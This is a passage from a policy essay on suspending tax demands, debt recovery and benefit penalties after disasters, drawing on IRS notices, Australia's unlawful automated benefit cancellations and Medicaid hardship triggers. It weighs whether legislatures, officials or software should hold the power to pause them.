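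The law's supporters expected the early letters to stop. Jason Smith, who chairs the House committee responsible for tax, said people could rebuild "without the hassle of a premature IRS notice demanding payment", according to Thomson Reuters' *Disaster tax relief bill signed into law*. The Taxpayer Advocate also thought the law would eliminate an unnecessary notice.

The IRS has interpreted it more narrowly. The August 2026 version of its staff manual, *25.16.1 Program Guidelines* (2026), still allows the agency to send a first notice of the balance during the postponement, but generally bars it from demanding payment until the postponement ends. The notice must reflect the postponed deadline "either via a coversheet or within the notice".

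A letter telling the family that it owes $2,000 and has until 16 October would be reasonable, and more useful than sending nothing, because people forget deadlines that are six months away. The coversheet option is more worrying because in 2024 the IRS put its coversheet on top of a letter that demanded payment within 21 days. Doing the same now would probably violate the ban on early demands. To comply, the IRS would have to put the coversheet on a letter that states the balance without demanding it yet.

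The manual also no longer contains the explicit exception for section 6303 demands, and the strongest disaster code now suspends "most" notices to individuals. The manual now requires the IRS to suspend or adjust notices to reflect disaster relief before sending them. These instructions are better, but it is unclear whether anyone has rewritten the software that issues the letters. Disaster codes also generally take 5 to 10 days to reach an account.

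The IRS still seems to expect some wrong letters. On 25 August 2026, five days after the date of the new manual, the IRS (2026) announced relief for parts of Nebraska where wildfires had begun on 12 March. It said that people who receive a penalty notice for missing a postponed deadline should phone the number on the notice to have the penalty removed. It mentioned the new law only in connection with refunds. The 2025 amendment deals with demands under section 6303, so it does not by itself prevent a mistaken penalty.

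Better letter software could not solve another problem in the Nebraska case. The IRS announced the relief in August, more than five months after the fires began, and backdated it to 12 March. A taxpayer there who filed in April without paying could have received an ordinary demand in May. That demand would have been correct at the time, because no postponement existed yet, but the backdated relief would have made it wrong.

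### The disputed letter in Townsville

There is much less evidence from Australia. In February 2019, floods in Townsville, a city in north Queensland, killed three people and damaged more than 3,000 homes. The Department of Human Services suspended debt work in the affected postcodes. That July, people began to report that this work had resumed.

According to *Labor fails to nail robo-debt claim* (2019), by AAP FactCheck, the fact-checking arm of an Australian news agency, Guardian Australia reported on 17 July that Centrelink staff had resumed compliance work in Townsville. Michael Murray, a lawyer at the local community legal service, told the paper that more clients were seeking advice about robodebts. The mayor, Jenny Hill, said that resuming the work would make things worse in a town that was still recovering.

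On 30 July, Anthony Albanese, then leader of the opposition, asked in parliament whether flood victims had received debt notices. Stuart Robert, the minister responsible, replied that no victims in the four postcodes around Townsville had received one "under the income compliance program", then the official name for Robodebt. In a press release the same day, he said that recovery under this programme had not restarted and would not in the foreseeable future.

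The next day Bill Shorten, the opposition's spokesman on government services, published a redacted letter from Centrelink to an address in one of Townsville's postcodes. It was dated 8 July, headed "Account Payable", and had a section on "Why you owe money". The recipient had until 6 August to pay, about the four weeks the agency normally allows.

Robert told parliament that the department routinely suspended such work after a disaster, generally for six months, and that he had asked it to extend the suspension in northern Queensland. In a television interview that day, he said that debt recovery had been suspended without a break since 1 February. But he said the department had resumed compliance work, which includes checking people's records for possible overpayments, on 2 July "of their own volition". He said that he found out on 22 July and stopped that work too.

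By this account, compliance work restarted about a month before the usual six months were over, and the minister did not learn of it for 20 days. He had therefore known for eight days when he made his statement in parliament, which covered debt notices but not the compliance work.

AAP FactCheck rated the statement "ambiguous" because it could not establish whether the statement was true. That depended on what kind of debt the letter concerned, which AAP FactCheck did not identify. Centrelink raises debts for many reasons, and Robert had spoken only about the income compliance programme. If the letter came from that programme and the recipient was a flood victim, his statement was false. If the debt had some other cause, the statement could be literally true even if a flood victim had received the letter.

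The letter came six days after compliance work resumed. That is quick for a new debt but possible, since the review of Deanna Amato's case took about 27 hours. The debt could also have been much older, so the timing doesn't show whether it was new.

Robert's broader claim in the interview, that no debt work or recovery had commenced, is harder to defend, because a bill with a due date is an attempt to recover money, whatever kind of debt it concerns. But the evidence is a single letter and a lawyer's impression of his caseload. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people in Townsville received such a bill, so this evidence does not show that the suspension failed on a scale close to that of the American one.

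### Relief that did not reach every letter

In both countries, demands could still reach people in the disaster area after officials had granted relief. An official can give a county until October to pay with one announcement, but the agency then has to change the date from which it charges interest and penalties, the date on the first demand, the conditions for a penalty notice and the list of people whose benefits or refunds it takes. In 2023, the IRS changed the legal deadline but left the first demand unchanged.

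The Townsville case, if the minister's account is right, went wrong in a different way. After the flood, the department stopped both looking for new debts and recovering debts. It then started looking for new debts again while recovery remained on hold, apparently without telling him. In that situation, a hold on recovery works only if it is applied to each new debt before the first bill goes out. Better software would not necessarily have prevented the problem, because people decided to resume the work.

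An agency could look for such gaps by checking which program or team is responsible for each letter, penalty and deduction that might affect a family in a flooded county, and whether the disaster code stops it. The IRS could have found this gap in its own manual, which listed the demand for payment as an exception.

If the IRS had found the gap before the storms, it would still have had to fix it, since it believed that the law required the demand and could not quickly change the letter. But it would have had time to ask Congress for an amendment or to prepare a first page with the right date. Instead, the IRS took 11 months from the apology to include the correct date in the envelope, and the law changed 19 months after that.

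## Deciding who may suspend the rules

In 2023 the IRS believed the law required it to send its early demands, and Congress did not change that law until December 2025. An official with the legal power to hold the letters back could have done so in an afternoon. But officials can use such a power badly or too late, and sometimes the software runs as if they did not have it. This last problem cost 964 unemployed Australians four weeks of income. Their case did not involve a disaster, but it shows in unusual detail what can happen when a legislature leaves a decision to officials and nobody changes the software.

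### How "must cancel" became "may cancel"

Australians on unemployment benefits have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and do other tasks in return. Since July 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who fail to do so without a good reason. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, Services Australia decides on the heavier penalties, and outside employment agencies record most of the failures.

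The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how someone could lose her benefit. After five demerits, Services Australia checked whether she was able to meet the system's requirements. If it thought she was, she entered the "penalty zone", where her first failure cost her one week's payment and her second cost two. The third cancelled her benefit, and she had to wait four weeks and apply again. Someone with a partner received $715.10 a fortnight, so the four-week wait cost her about $1,430.

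Until 2022, the law required the agency to impose the penalty if a person had persistently failed to meet her obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An official considered the excuse and, if it wasn't good enough, recorded the failure. The software then cancelled the payment, which was consistent with the law because there was nothing left to decide.

In April 2022, parliament replaced "must" with "may". The official now also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was an appropriate response. For example, if someone missed a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but turned up later the same day, the official could let her keep her benefit.

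But nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded the failure. Officials did not consider the second question either.

DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". Services Australia asked about the missing "must" in April 2021, when the bill was still a draft, and called a meeting about it "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR repeated that it did not intend to change any processes, and Services Australia seems not to have pursued the matter.

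Routine checks did not find the mistake. DEWR tested the software against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the law. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions without a legal basis, but its staff believed these cancellations were lawful.

### Ten months to press pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed the problem. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. On 4 July 2024, DEWR's Secretary, its top official, paused the cancellations.

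The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, when it knew only that there was a risk. But he thought the draft advice gave it enough reason to act at once, and that by waiting it had left job seekers to bear the risk of its mistake. The system made 985 of these cancellations in 27 months, or about 36 a month, so pausing them would have cost only about $50,000 a month. This estimate ignores any effect on how seriously people took their obligations, but it is hard to see why DEWR needed final legal advice before pausing.

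The people who lost money were often poorly equipped to cope with the loss. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46 per cent were First Nations people, who made up about 16 per cent of those using the employment service. A quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

The July pause covered only cancellations for persistent failures under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, so people could still lose one or two weeks' payment under the same section. It also did not cover section 42AM, which applies when the agency has suspended someone's payment and the person does not get back in touch within four weeks. After the Secretary's decision, the automated system wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments under section 42AM. The Secretary paused that provision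 on 24 September 2024, and paused the one-week and two-week penalties, along with one other kind, in March 2025. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning a job seeker by letter that her payment might be cancelled after her next failure.

In his first report, the Ombudsman found that the section 42AF(2) cancellations were unlawful, that the agencies had not consulted properly or checked their systems, and that the pause came too late. He also found that DEWR had never created a "Digital Protections Framework", a set of safeguards for automation that the 2022 act required. DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations and promised not to resume cancellations until the department could show that the process was lawful.

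His second report, in December 2025, criticised the compensation. DEWR had decided to pay only people who would have kept their benefit if an official had properly considered their case. By 1 December, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445. Anyone who had also needed to borrow money or pay late fees had to claim separately.

DEWR argued that its compensation scheme required it to assess each person's actual loss. But the Ombudsman thought it unfair to ask people for three-year-old evidence when the error was the agency's own. It is very hard to work out afterwards how an official would have used a discretion that nobody exercised. DEWR had not recommended compensation for 313 of the 964 people, and paying them at the same average rate would have cost about $450,000.

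The same report suggests that putting an official back in charge may not be enough. Services Australia relies on the employment agencies for background about each job seeker. The Ombudsman found that the agencies' records were often thin and generic, so an official might not know that a job seeker's house had flooded.

### The restart in October 2026

In December 2025, the government announced $44 million to repair the system, mostly for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that someone would consider each person's circumstances, such as domestic violence or a risk of homelessness, before the agency reduced or cancelled a payment.

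Those decision-makers are not yet in place. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), the new Secretary, wrote that penalties under section 42AF(2) would not resume until they were, probably in the first quarter of 2027. But DEWR resumed cancellations under section 42AM on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. The Digital Protections Framework is still a draft, more than four years after parliament required it.

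Welfare groups had urged the government to drop the restart because of unresolved legal concerns, as The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports. They were alarmed partly because of the scale. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports that the resumed rules led to more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause. The Ombudsman's reports covered 985 cancellations, so a small error rate in the resumed process could affect more people than the original mistake did.

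### What the law allows an agency to suspend

An agency generally cannot excuse people from a legal obligation unless a law allows it to. The US Treasury, for example, can postpone tax deadlines after a disaster only because the tax code authorizes this. If a statute says that an agency "must" cancel a payment, an official who stops the cancellations out of sympathy may be breaking the law, even if the software is easy to switch off. DEWR's Secretary would probably have struggled to justify her pause before 2022. The word "may" made the automatic cancellations unlawful, but it also allowed her to stop them.

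An official who has discretion must use it in each case. She can follow a staff manual as a guide, but if she treats it as a fixed rule, lawyers say she has fettered her discretion. Suppose a manual sensibly recommends a hold for families whose homes had water above the floorboards. An official who refuses a hold to a family whose car and payslips washed away, solely because their floor stayed dry, has applied the manual as a fixed rule and not considered their case.

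Software with fixed conditions can easily do the same. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for people preparing Australian legislation, says that Senate committees check whether an automated system might fetter a discretion "by inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social services, warns that automating a discretionary decision may mean that nobody has lawfully exercised the discretion.

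This is awkward in an emergency, because an official who suspends all recovery in a county is not considering families one by one either. Families who benefit are unlikely to sue, but one just outside the county line might reasonably complain that nobody looked at its case. It is safer for the legislature to write the county-wide suspension into law, or to give an official an express power to act for a whole group, as the Dutch did when they widened their hardship clause.

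Section 6A of the Australian act lets DEWR's Secretary arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. The section refers to decisions in general, so it arguably covers discretionary ones too. Even if it does, the duty to consider the case remains, and the software that cancelled people's benefits used only the recorded failure.

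A language model that reads a person's file and weighs her circumstances would be a harder case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide says the courts have not clearly settled whether every discretion must be exercised by a person. It advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating discretion.

### Australia's plans for a general law

The Robodebt Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government has moved slowly. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, and in August 2025 the Attorney-General's Department said in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) that it was still "considering" a framework. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the government listed developing one among its AI safety priorities in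 July 2026.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the private member's bill described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) on 7 September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that it would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a parliamentary tracking site, the bill would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. The bill would not authorise any new automation. The site records no vote on it, and such bills seldom pass without government support.

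A ban on automating discretion would not have been enough to protect the job seekers. The cancellations were already unlawful, and the people running the system didn't realise they were automating a discretion. The bill's requirement to assess risks might have helped more, if it had made someone compare the software with the new wording of the act.

A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when agencies and organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have a duty to be transparent about automated decisions, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). This may help people find out that a computer was involved, but it does not give anyone the power to stop an automated decision.

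### The case for a rule made by the legislature

Suppose parliament passes a law that stops recovery for 90 days wherever the government declares a disaster. Lawyers would call this a rule, because the legislature has decided in advance what happens. A law against deductions that are "unreasonable in the circumstances" would be a standard, because someone has to judge each case afterwards. Rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply.

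If 20,000 families need a hold after a large flood and an official spends half an hour on each, the work takes 10,000 hours. A hundred officials doing nothing else would need almost three weeks, by which time many reminders would have gone out. A rule could protect all of the families on the first day, but only if the legislature had foreseen the problem.

A rule also treats everyone in the county alike, including people who would never have thought to ask for help. This means it also helps families whose houses did not flood, which a legislature can accept if the rule only delays debt collection, but not if it waives the debts. At 5 per cent interest, delaying a $2,000 debt for 90 days costs the agency about $25, or $500,000 for 20,000 families. Waiving those debts would cost $40 million.

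A government can make a rule fit better by adding exceptions, but then someone has to use them. *The Automated Welfare State* describes what happened when US law required states to check electronically on the work of home carers for disabled people. Arkansas adopted an app that recorded a breach if a carer left the property on an errand or to accompany the client. The state could have exempted people who managed their own care, as Virginia did, but it neglected to.

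The best argument for the legislature is probably accountability. Its members vote in public, and anyone can read the result. They also can't know whose house the next flood will hit, so they would find it hard to favour their friends, although whoever declares the disaster might not find it hard. But legislators don't write the software. Zouridis and colleagues found that IT engineers in large Dutch agencies had, if anything, gained discretion since 2000, as small teams proposed one change after another. In Australia, software kept applying an old law for 27 months after a new one had given people a chance to keep their benefit. Someone therefore has to check that the software follows the published rules.

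### The case for an official

An official can respond to situations no legislature thought of. She can see that a job seeker who came in the afternoon instead of the morning doesn't deserve to lose a month's income, or that a family needs a hold even though only its street flooded.

Discretion does not always produce a better fit. Australia's Tax Ombudsman examined how the tax office decides whether to cancel interest on late payments. According to Accountants Daily's *Tax Ombudsman hands down GIC remission review findings*, the office's guidance was so vague that officials turned down some deserving applicants and approved others they should have refused. The office had also tightened its approach in late 2023 without clearly telling taxpayers. More detailed guidance would help, but if it is too rigid, officials end up applying a fixed policy again. A reasonable compromise is to list relevant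 factors with examples and have officials record their reasons.

Discretion is sometimes faster than a rule. When something unexpected happens, a senior official with the right power can stop a whole process the same day. DEWR's Secretary paused four kinds of penalty between July 2024 and March 2025 without waiting for a new law. But she did so ten months after her department first heard of the problem. The person who runs a programme has reasons to keep it going, and may want to be certain before admitting that it is unlawful. A law could counter this by requiring a pause once the agency receives written advice that its decisions are probably unlawful, unless the official publishes reasons for continuing.

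Unequal treatment is a more serious worry. Zouridis and colleagues recall that Dutch officials, when few detailed rules or outside checks limited them, gave women students smaller grants because they supposed women could sew their own clothes. After a flood, even an honest official might similarly believe an articulate homeowner more readily than a tenant who struggles to explain himself. Publishing how many requests the agency grants in each area would make such patterns easier to spot, and written reasons would make it harder for officials to do favours for friends.

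People can also hold an official to account by asking for her reasons and appealing, but few do. *The Automated Welfare State* estimates that outside tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts. Appeals may also become slower, since Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies. Appeals are valuable to the people who bring them, but an agency can't rely on appeals to reveal errors in its software.

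### The case for the automated system itself

At least in theory, a system with its own discretion could act as quickly as a rule and give each person some of the attention an official would, even in events that no rule covers.

Experiments can partly answer whether current language models judge exceptions well. *The Automated Welfare State* describes an earlier attempt at automation, in which Australia's disability insurance agency piloted a chatbot called Nadia that was meant to take over parts of case management. The agency abandoned it because a single wrong decision might disrupt a person's ability to live a normal life. Nadia's limits are weak evidence of what today's models can do, but the consequences of a wrong decision are the same.

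Software generally treats identical cases identically, as defenders of automation often point out, although a language model may not unless its developers take care. This consistency also means that a software mistake affects everyone with the same facts. The jobseeker system had at least five other errors, and the repair for the first two caused the third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. Predictive models can also make more mistakes about some groups. One Flemish tool for predicting long-term unemployment was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly classify foreign-born job seekers as high risk. Defenders also point out that a computer has no personal ties that could lead to favouritism, but a person who controls its instructions could favour thousands of people with one edit.

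Software can help with accountability by keeping a complete record. DEWR could eventually identify and review all 985 decisions, which would have been much harder if officials had made them informally. But a record doesn't make anyone responsible. The law treated the cancellations as the Secretary's decisions, yet for 17 months apparently nobody at DEWR realised that the discretion existed and that no one was using it. Under a legal fiction of this kind, people can know whom to sue, but someone still needs to know what the software is doing.

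The objections are much weaker if the system can only help people. If software wrongly grants a 90-day hold on a $2,000 debt, the agency loses about $25, plus whatever it can no longer collect because the debtor has moved or gone bankrupt. If it wrongly cancels a benefit, someone may lose $1,430 and then her home. So it makes sense to let software grant short holds by itself and leave refusals to an official. Some people would lie to get a hold, but capping the number of holds per person would limit the cost.

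### Which power belongs with whom

The table applies these arguments to the decisions an agency is likely to face. "Easy to undo" refers to the effects on people as well as the computer record. If someone loses her flat because an agency cancelled her benefit, reinstating the benefit won't get the flat back, even though the agency can do that in minutes.

| Decision | Easy to undo? | People affected | Judgement needed | Who should hold the power |
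|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause recovery in a declared disaster area | Yes | Thousands | Little | The legislature, through an emergency rule that software applies |
| Pause recovery after an event that no rule covers | Yes | Thousands | Some | A named senior official, under a statutory power with a time limit |
| Stop a process that is probably unlawful | Yes | Everyone in it | Some | A senior official, with a legal duty to act or publish reasons |
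| Grant one household a short hold | Yes | One household | Little | Software may grant it, but only an official may refuse |
| Agree a long hold or much smaller instalments | Mostly | One household | Much | An official |
| Waive one household's debt | No | One household | Much | An official under a hardship clause, with written reasons |
| Waive the debts of a whole group | No | Thousands | Much | The legislature, or an official with an express power to act for groups |
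| Cancel a benefit where the law says "may" | No | One person at a time | Much | An official who has considered the person's circumstances |

Where the law still says "must cancel", an official has no discretion, so the legislature would have to decide whether people need protection during a disaster. It could protect them with an emergency rule that pauses cancellations, or by changing "must" to "may". The second option helps only if the agency also changes its software and hires enough people to make the decisions.

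Several of these powers can apply to the same family, one after another. If the family is still living in a motel when an emergency hold ends, an official can extend the hold or waive the debt.

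## Choosing the signal that an emergency has begun

An emergency rule protects nobody until something switches it on. After the Nebraska wildfires, that took more than five months.

The trigger for emergency rules can be an official declaration, a published statistic such as the local unemployment rate, or an alert from a model that monitors satellite images, missed payments or returned mail for signs of disruption. An ideal trigger would work quickly, cover the people who need help, rarely go off without cause and be hard to manipulate. No trigger does all four well, so the choice depends largely on the harm a mistake would do.

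### Medicaid's new work requirement

The United States has written the first two kinds of trigger into the rules of Medicaid, its public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for Medicaid, published the details in June 2026.

CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that to get or keep their insurance, many adults aged 19 to 64 will have to work, volunteer or train for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn $580 a month. States generally have to apply the requirement from January 2027. If a state can't confirm from its own data that someone has met it, the state sends her a notice giving her 30 days to show that she has met it or is exempt. If she doesn't, she may lose her insurance. If a flood closes a hotel,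 its cleaners could therefore lose their health insurance as well as their wages.

Congress let states grant hardship exceptions, under which the state treats a person as having met the work requirement for a given month. Two depend on personal circumstances (a hospital stay or similar care, and travel for medical treatment), and people have to ask for them. The other two cover everyone in a county, one where the president has declared an emergency or disaster and the other where unemployment is high. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Congress Wanted to Protect Residents of Areas with High Unemployment* (2026), the unemployment exception came out of concerns that people would lose their insurance despite trying their best to find work.

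States don't have to offer any of the four exceptions. Before the rule came out, 29 states told KFF, a health policy research organisation, that they planned to adopt at least one. Davis (2026) points out in *CMS drops interim final rule implementing Medicaid work requirements* that the rule then required states to adopt all four or none. Even so, the unemployment exception is optional in practice, because it takes effect only if the state asks CMS to apply it to particular counties.

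By November, Missouri was one of three states declining the hardship exceptions, according to Missouri Independent's *Missouri among 3 states declining hardship exceptions to Medicaid work requirements* (2026). The state says existing exemptions will protect people in medical emergencies, but those exemptions do not help a healthy person whose workplace has flooded.

The first cancellations may come later than planned. On 13 November 2026, CMS announced an optional "hold harmless" period for states that start on time. These states must still check who meets the work requirement, but they can suspend refusals and cancellations for people who are otherwise eligible (KFF, *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements*, 2026). The option runs until 30 June 2027 (Landi, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, 2026).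 States that use it will have some time to find out whether their disaster triggers work before a mistake causes anyone to lose insurance.

### Waiting for an official declaration

A declaration is easy for software to check, because a county is either on the list or not. But it works well as a trigger only if the people who make declarations mean the same thing by "emergency" as the people who wrote the rule.

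The Medicaid law accepts presidential declarations under two acts. The Stafford Act covers hurricanes, floods, fires and similar events. A declaration under it ordinarily names the affected areas and the dates of the event, known as the incident period. The National Emergencies Act gives the president special powers in many kinds of crisis. Emergencies under that act typically have no fixed end date and often no clear location.

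The president has declared emergencies at the southern and northern borders without naming particular states, and a 2022 emergency concerning Americans held hostage abroad is still in effect. In the explanation accompanying its rule, CMS (2026) warns that the law, read literally, could excuse everyone subject to the work requirement in any state on the Canadian or Mexican border that adopted the exceptions, for as long as the border emergency lasted.

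CMS therefore narrowed the exception to places where a national emergency affects people's ability to meet the work requirement, whether that is one county, several counties or a whole state. A state must notify CMS when it plans to use the exception, and CMS will look at evidence such as the effect on local businesses.

This seems reasonable for what Congress called a "short-term hardship" exception, but it makes the trigger harder to automate. Software can look up whether the president has signed a declaration, but a person has to judge whether an emergency is keeping people from working. An agency that dislikes exemptions could use that judgement to refuse them.

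Leaving out the National Emergencies Act would have been simpler, but it might have excluded some real disasters. The president's proclamation about the 2026 flooding in Hawaii cited that act, according to CMS's letter to the state, *Hawaii Flooding 2026 Disaster Relief Request 1* (2026).

The bigger problem with declarations is that they come late. CMS gives the example of landslides in Alaska on 25 August 2024, which the president declared a disaster 80 days later, on 13 November. The Hawaiian storms lasted from 10 to 24 March, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Deadline nears for disaster unemployment assistance* (2026), and the proclamation followed on 15 April, backdated to 10 March.

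Declarations are slow partly because their main purpose is to release federal aid. Officials usually survey the damage first, and the governor has to show that the state cannot cope alone. A delay of several weeks may be tolerable when the money is for rebuilding a road, but it is much too long for software that sends a reminder on day 30.

Suppose the work requirement had already applied in Alaska in 2024, and a man met it by volunteering 20 hours a week for a charity. By 25 August he had done about 70 hours, and then the landslide closed the charity. He applied for Medicaid in September. As the Georgetown Center for Children and Families explains, states judge hardship on earlier months, which for a new applicant can be just the previous month. The state found him ten hours short for August, gave him 30 days to respond and turned him down in late October.

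The 13 November declaration would have excused him for August, but it came too late to prevent the refusal. He could not have asked for the disaster exception in October because it did not exist yet.

It would be unfair to expect a landslide victim to apply for relief. He might have moved or lost his records, and he might never hear about the declaration. CMS requires states that adopt the exceptions to excuse everyone living in the disaster area for the relevant months, without requiring a request or proof or asking how badly the disaster affected each person. It says disasters can prevent both people and local governments from functioning normally. The state must also tell people when an exception becomes available. But someone still has to find and reopen the cases that the software has already decided.

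The exception may also cover the wrong month, because its automatic part follows the dates of the disaster even when most of the lost work comes afterwards. In one of CMS's examples, a disaster lasts from 25 to 30 March and the president declares it on 1 May. The state must excuse people for March. A waitress would probably have met her March requirement before the disaster, but her restaurant might be closed for all of April. The state can excuse her for April only if it gets CMS's approval by showing that obstacles persist, such as closed businesses or people living in temporary housing.

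Disaster declarations are an imprecise way to find people who need help, although they are seldom made without a disaster. The Alaskan declaration was for "public assistance only", which mainly pays governments and some non-profit organisations for repairs and emergency work. The Medicaid law doesn't distinguish between types of assistance, so a county with damaged roads could qualify even if few residents lost any income.

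Politics can also influence declarations. Garrett and Sobel (2003), in *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, found that presidents declared disasters more often in states politically important to them. If pausing debt collection depends entirely on presidential declarations, people in less favoured states may get demands that others would be spared.

### Following a published statistic

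Medicaid's unemployment exception does not need a declaration. If $u$ is the national unemployment rate in per cent, a county qualifies when its own rate is at least

$$T = \min(8,\ 1.5u)$$

National unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One and a half times that is 6 per cent, which is the threshold because it is lower than 8 per cent. A county with 6.2 per cent unemployment could therefore qualify. The 8 per cent threshold applies only when national unemployment is above about 5.3 per cent.

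Tying the threshold to the national unemployment rate can make a county eligible even if its own rate hasn't changed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the national rate fell by a tenth of a point because thousands of people left the labour market, and people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. The threshold therefore dropped from 6.15 to 6 per cent, and a county that stayed at 6.1 per cent would have become eligible.

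Conversely, a county can lose its protection when a recession begins. If national unemployment rose to 5 per cent, the threshold would rise to 7.5 per cent, and a county still at 7 per cent would lose its protection just as jobs became harder to find elsewhere. The threshold cannot rise above 8 per cent, however.

The number of people who qualify also depends on how many months of data the agency averages. KFF's *A Look at the High Unemployment Hardship Exception to Medicaid Work Requirements* used average unemployment from February 2025 to January 2026 and estimated that 1.4 million people, or 7.5 per cent of the affected Medicaid group, live in qualifying counties in states that planned to adopt the exception or had not decided. There are 133 such counties, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *New Analysis*, and nine in ten of these people live in five states, including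 California and Michigan.

KFF Health News estimates that about 4.6 million people in 386 counties could qualify if a single month above the threshold in a year were enough. The two estimates use different data, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of period clearly has a large effect on how many people could qualify. A single month would also include places where unemployment rises every winter because farms or hotels have little work.

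An average avoids this by reacting more slowly. Suppose a hurricane raises a county's unemployment from 4 to 12 per cent. After one month, its 12-month average is only (11 × 4 + 12) ÷ 12 = 4.7 per cent. The average reaches 6 per cent after three months. By then, many people might have received a notice and lost their insurance.

Official figures also take time to publish. CMS says a county's figure may take several months to reflect widespread layoffs, so it lets states submit preliminary data from a reliable source, such as their own labour department.

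Data on claims for unemployment benefit can arrive much faster. After Hurricane Lowell hit the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi in September 2026, unemployment claims rose from 69 to about 1,800 within about two weeks, according to CBS News' *When disaster strikes, Medicaid work rules add barriers for potential enrollees* (2026). Applications for Medicaid rose by about 50 per cent in the following month. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Medicaid barriers mount for workers who lost jobs or healthcare after disasters* (2026) reports that unemployment claims in November were still six times their level before the storm. Such a rise is a very clear signal, although the state would have to estimate an unemployment rate from the number of claims.

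If CMS accepts a state's early data and the official figures later don't match, the state doesn't have to undo the exceptions it granted. This is fair to people who relied on those exceptions, but it also gives states a reason to submit the data that make conditions look worst. CMS can reject data it finds unpersuasive. Faking the official statistics would be much harder, since the federal government and the states produce them together for many other purposes.

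Unemployment is a sensible trigger for suspending a work requirement because it measures how hard it is to find work. It would be a poor trigger for suspending tax demands. A flood can destroy a thousand homes without putting many people out of work, and people who flee the county or give up looking for work may no longer be counted in its unemployment figures.

### Detecting a disaster from data

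Satellites can show some disasters before any official has signed a declaration. Kenya has used them for years in its Hunger Safety Net Programme, which pays cash to poor households in the dry north and extends the payments to more households during severe droughts. The trigger is the vegetation condition index, which compares how green the land looks now, $G$, with the lowest and highest values on record for the same place and time of year:

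$$\text{VCI} = 100 \times \frac{G - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}}$$

An index of 0 means that the land is as bare as it has ever been at that time of year, and 100 means that it has never been greener. Values below 20 count as severe drought and those below 10 as extreme drought. The programme uses a three-month average, so one dry week does not trigger payments, but a sudden drought takes longer to detect. The programme registered households and opened bank accounts for them in advance, so they don't have to apply when a drought comes.

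It would be very hard for anyone to fake how green a whole county is, but greenness is only an indirect measure of what people need. Shrubs that livestock can't eat also look green, and a flood that washes away homes may leave the surrounding land greener than before.

Togo used satellite and phone data to decide whom to help first in the pandemic, rather than to detect an emergency. Everyone knew there was an emergency, but the government had no complete register of poor households. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the solution. The researchers used a model based on satellite images to help find the 100 poorest districts. They then surveyed people by phone and trained a second model to estimate subscribers' poverty from how they used their phones.

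This approach wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer of the people it was meant for than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9 to 35 per cent more than a hypothetical complete social register would have. This is good evidence that phone data can help a government with poor records. A tax or benefit agency usually has addresses and incomes on file, so it would have less to gain from phone data, and it would also have to justify the intrusion. Togo's models did not have to detect the pandemic, so their results are little evidence of how well a model would detect a new disaster.

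Flood forecasts could warn an agency before an emergency begins. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used records from 5,680 river gauges to test how well a machine-learning model predicted floods at places not included in its training data. Its forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as same-day estimates from a leading global system, or better. Five days would be enough time to hold back a batch of letters before the water arrived. The model predicts only river flow, so an agency would still need to work out which homes the water was likely to reach.

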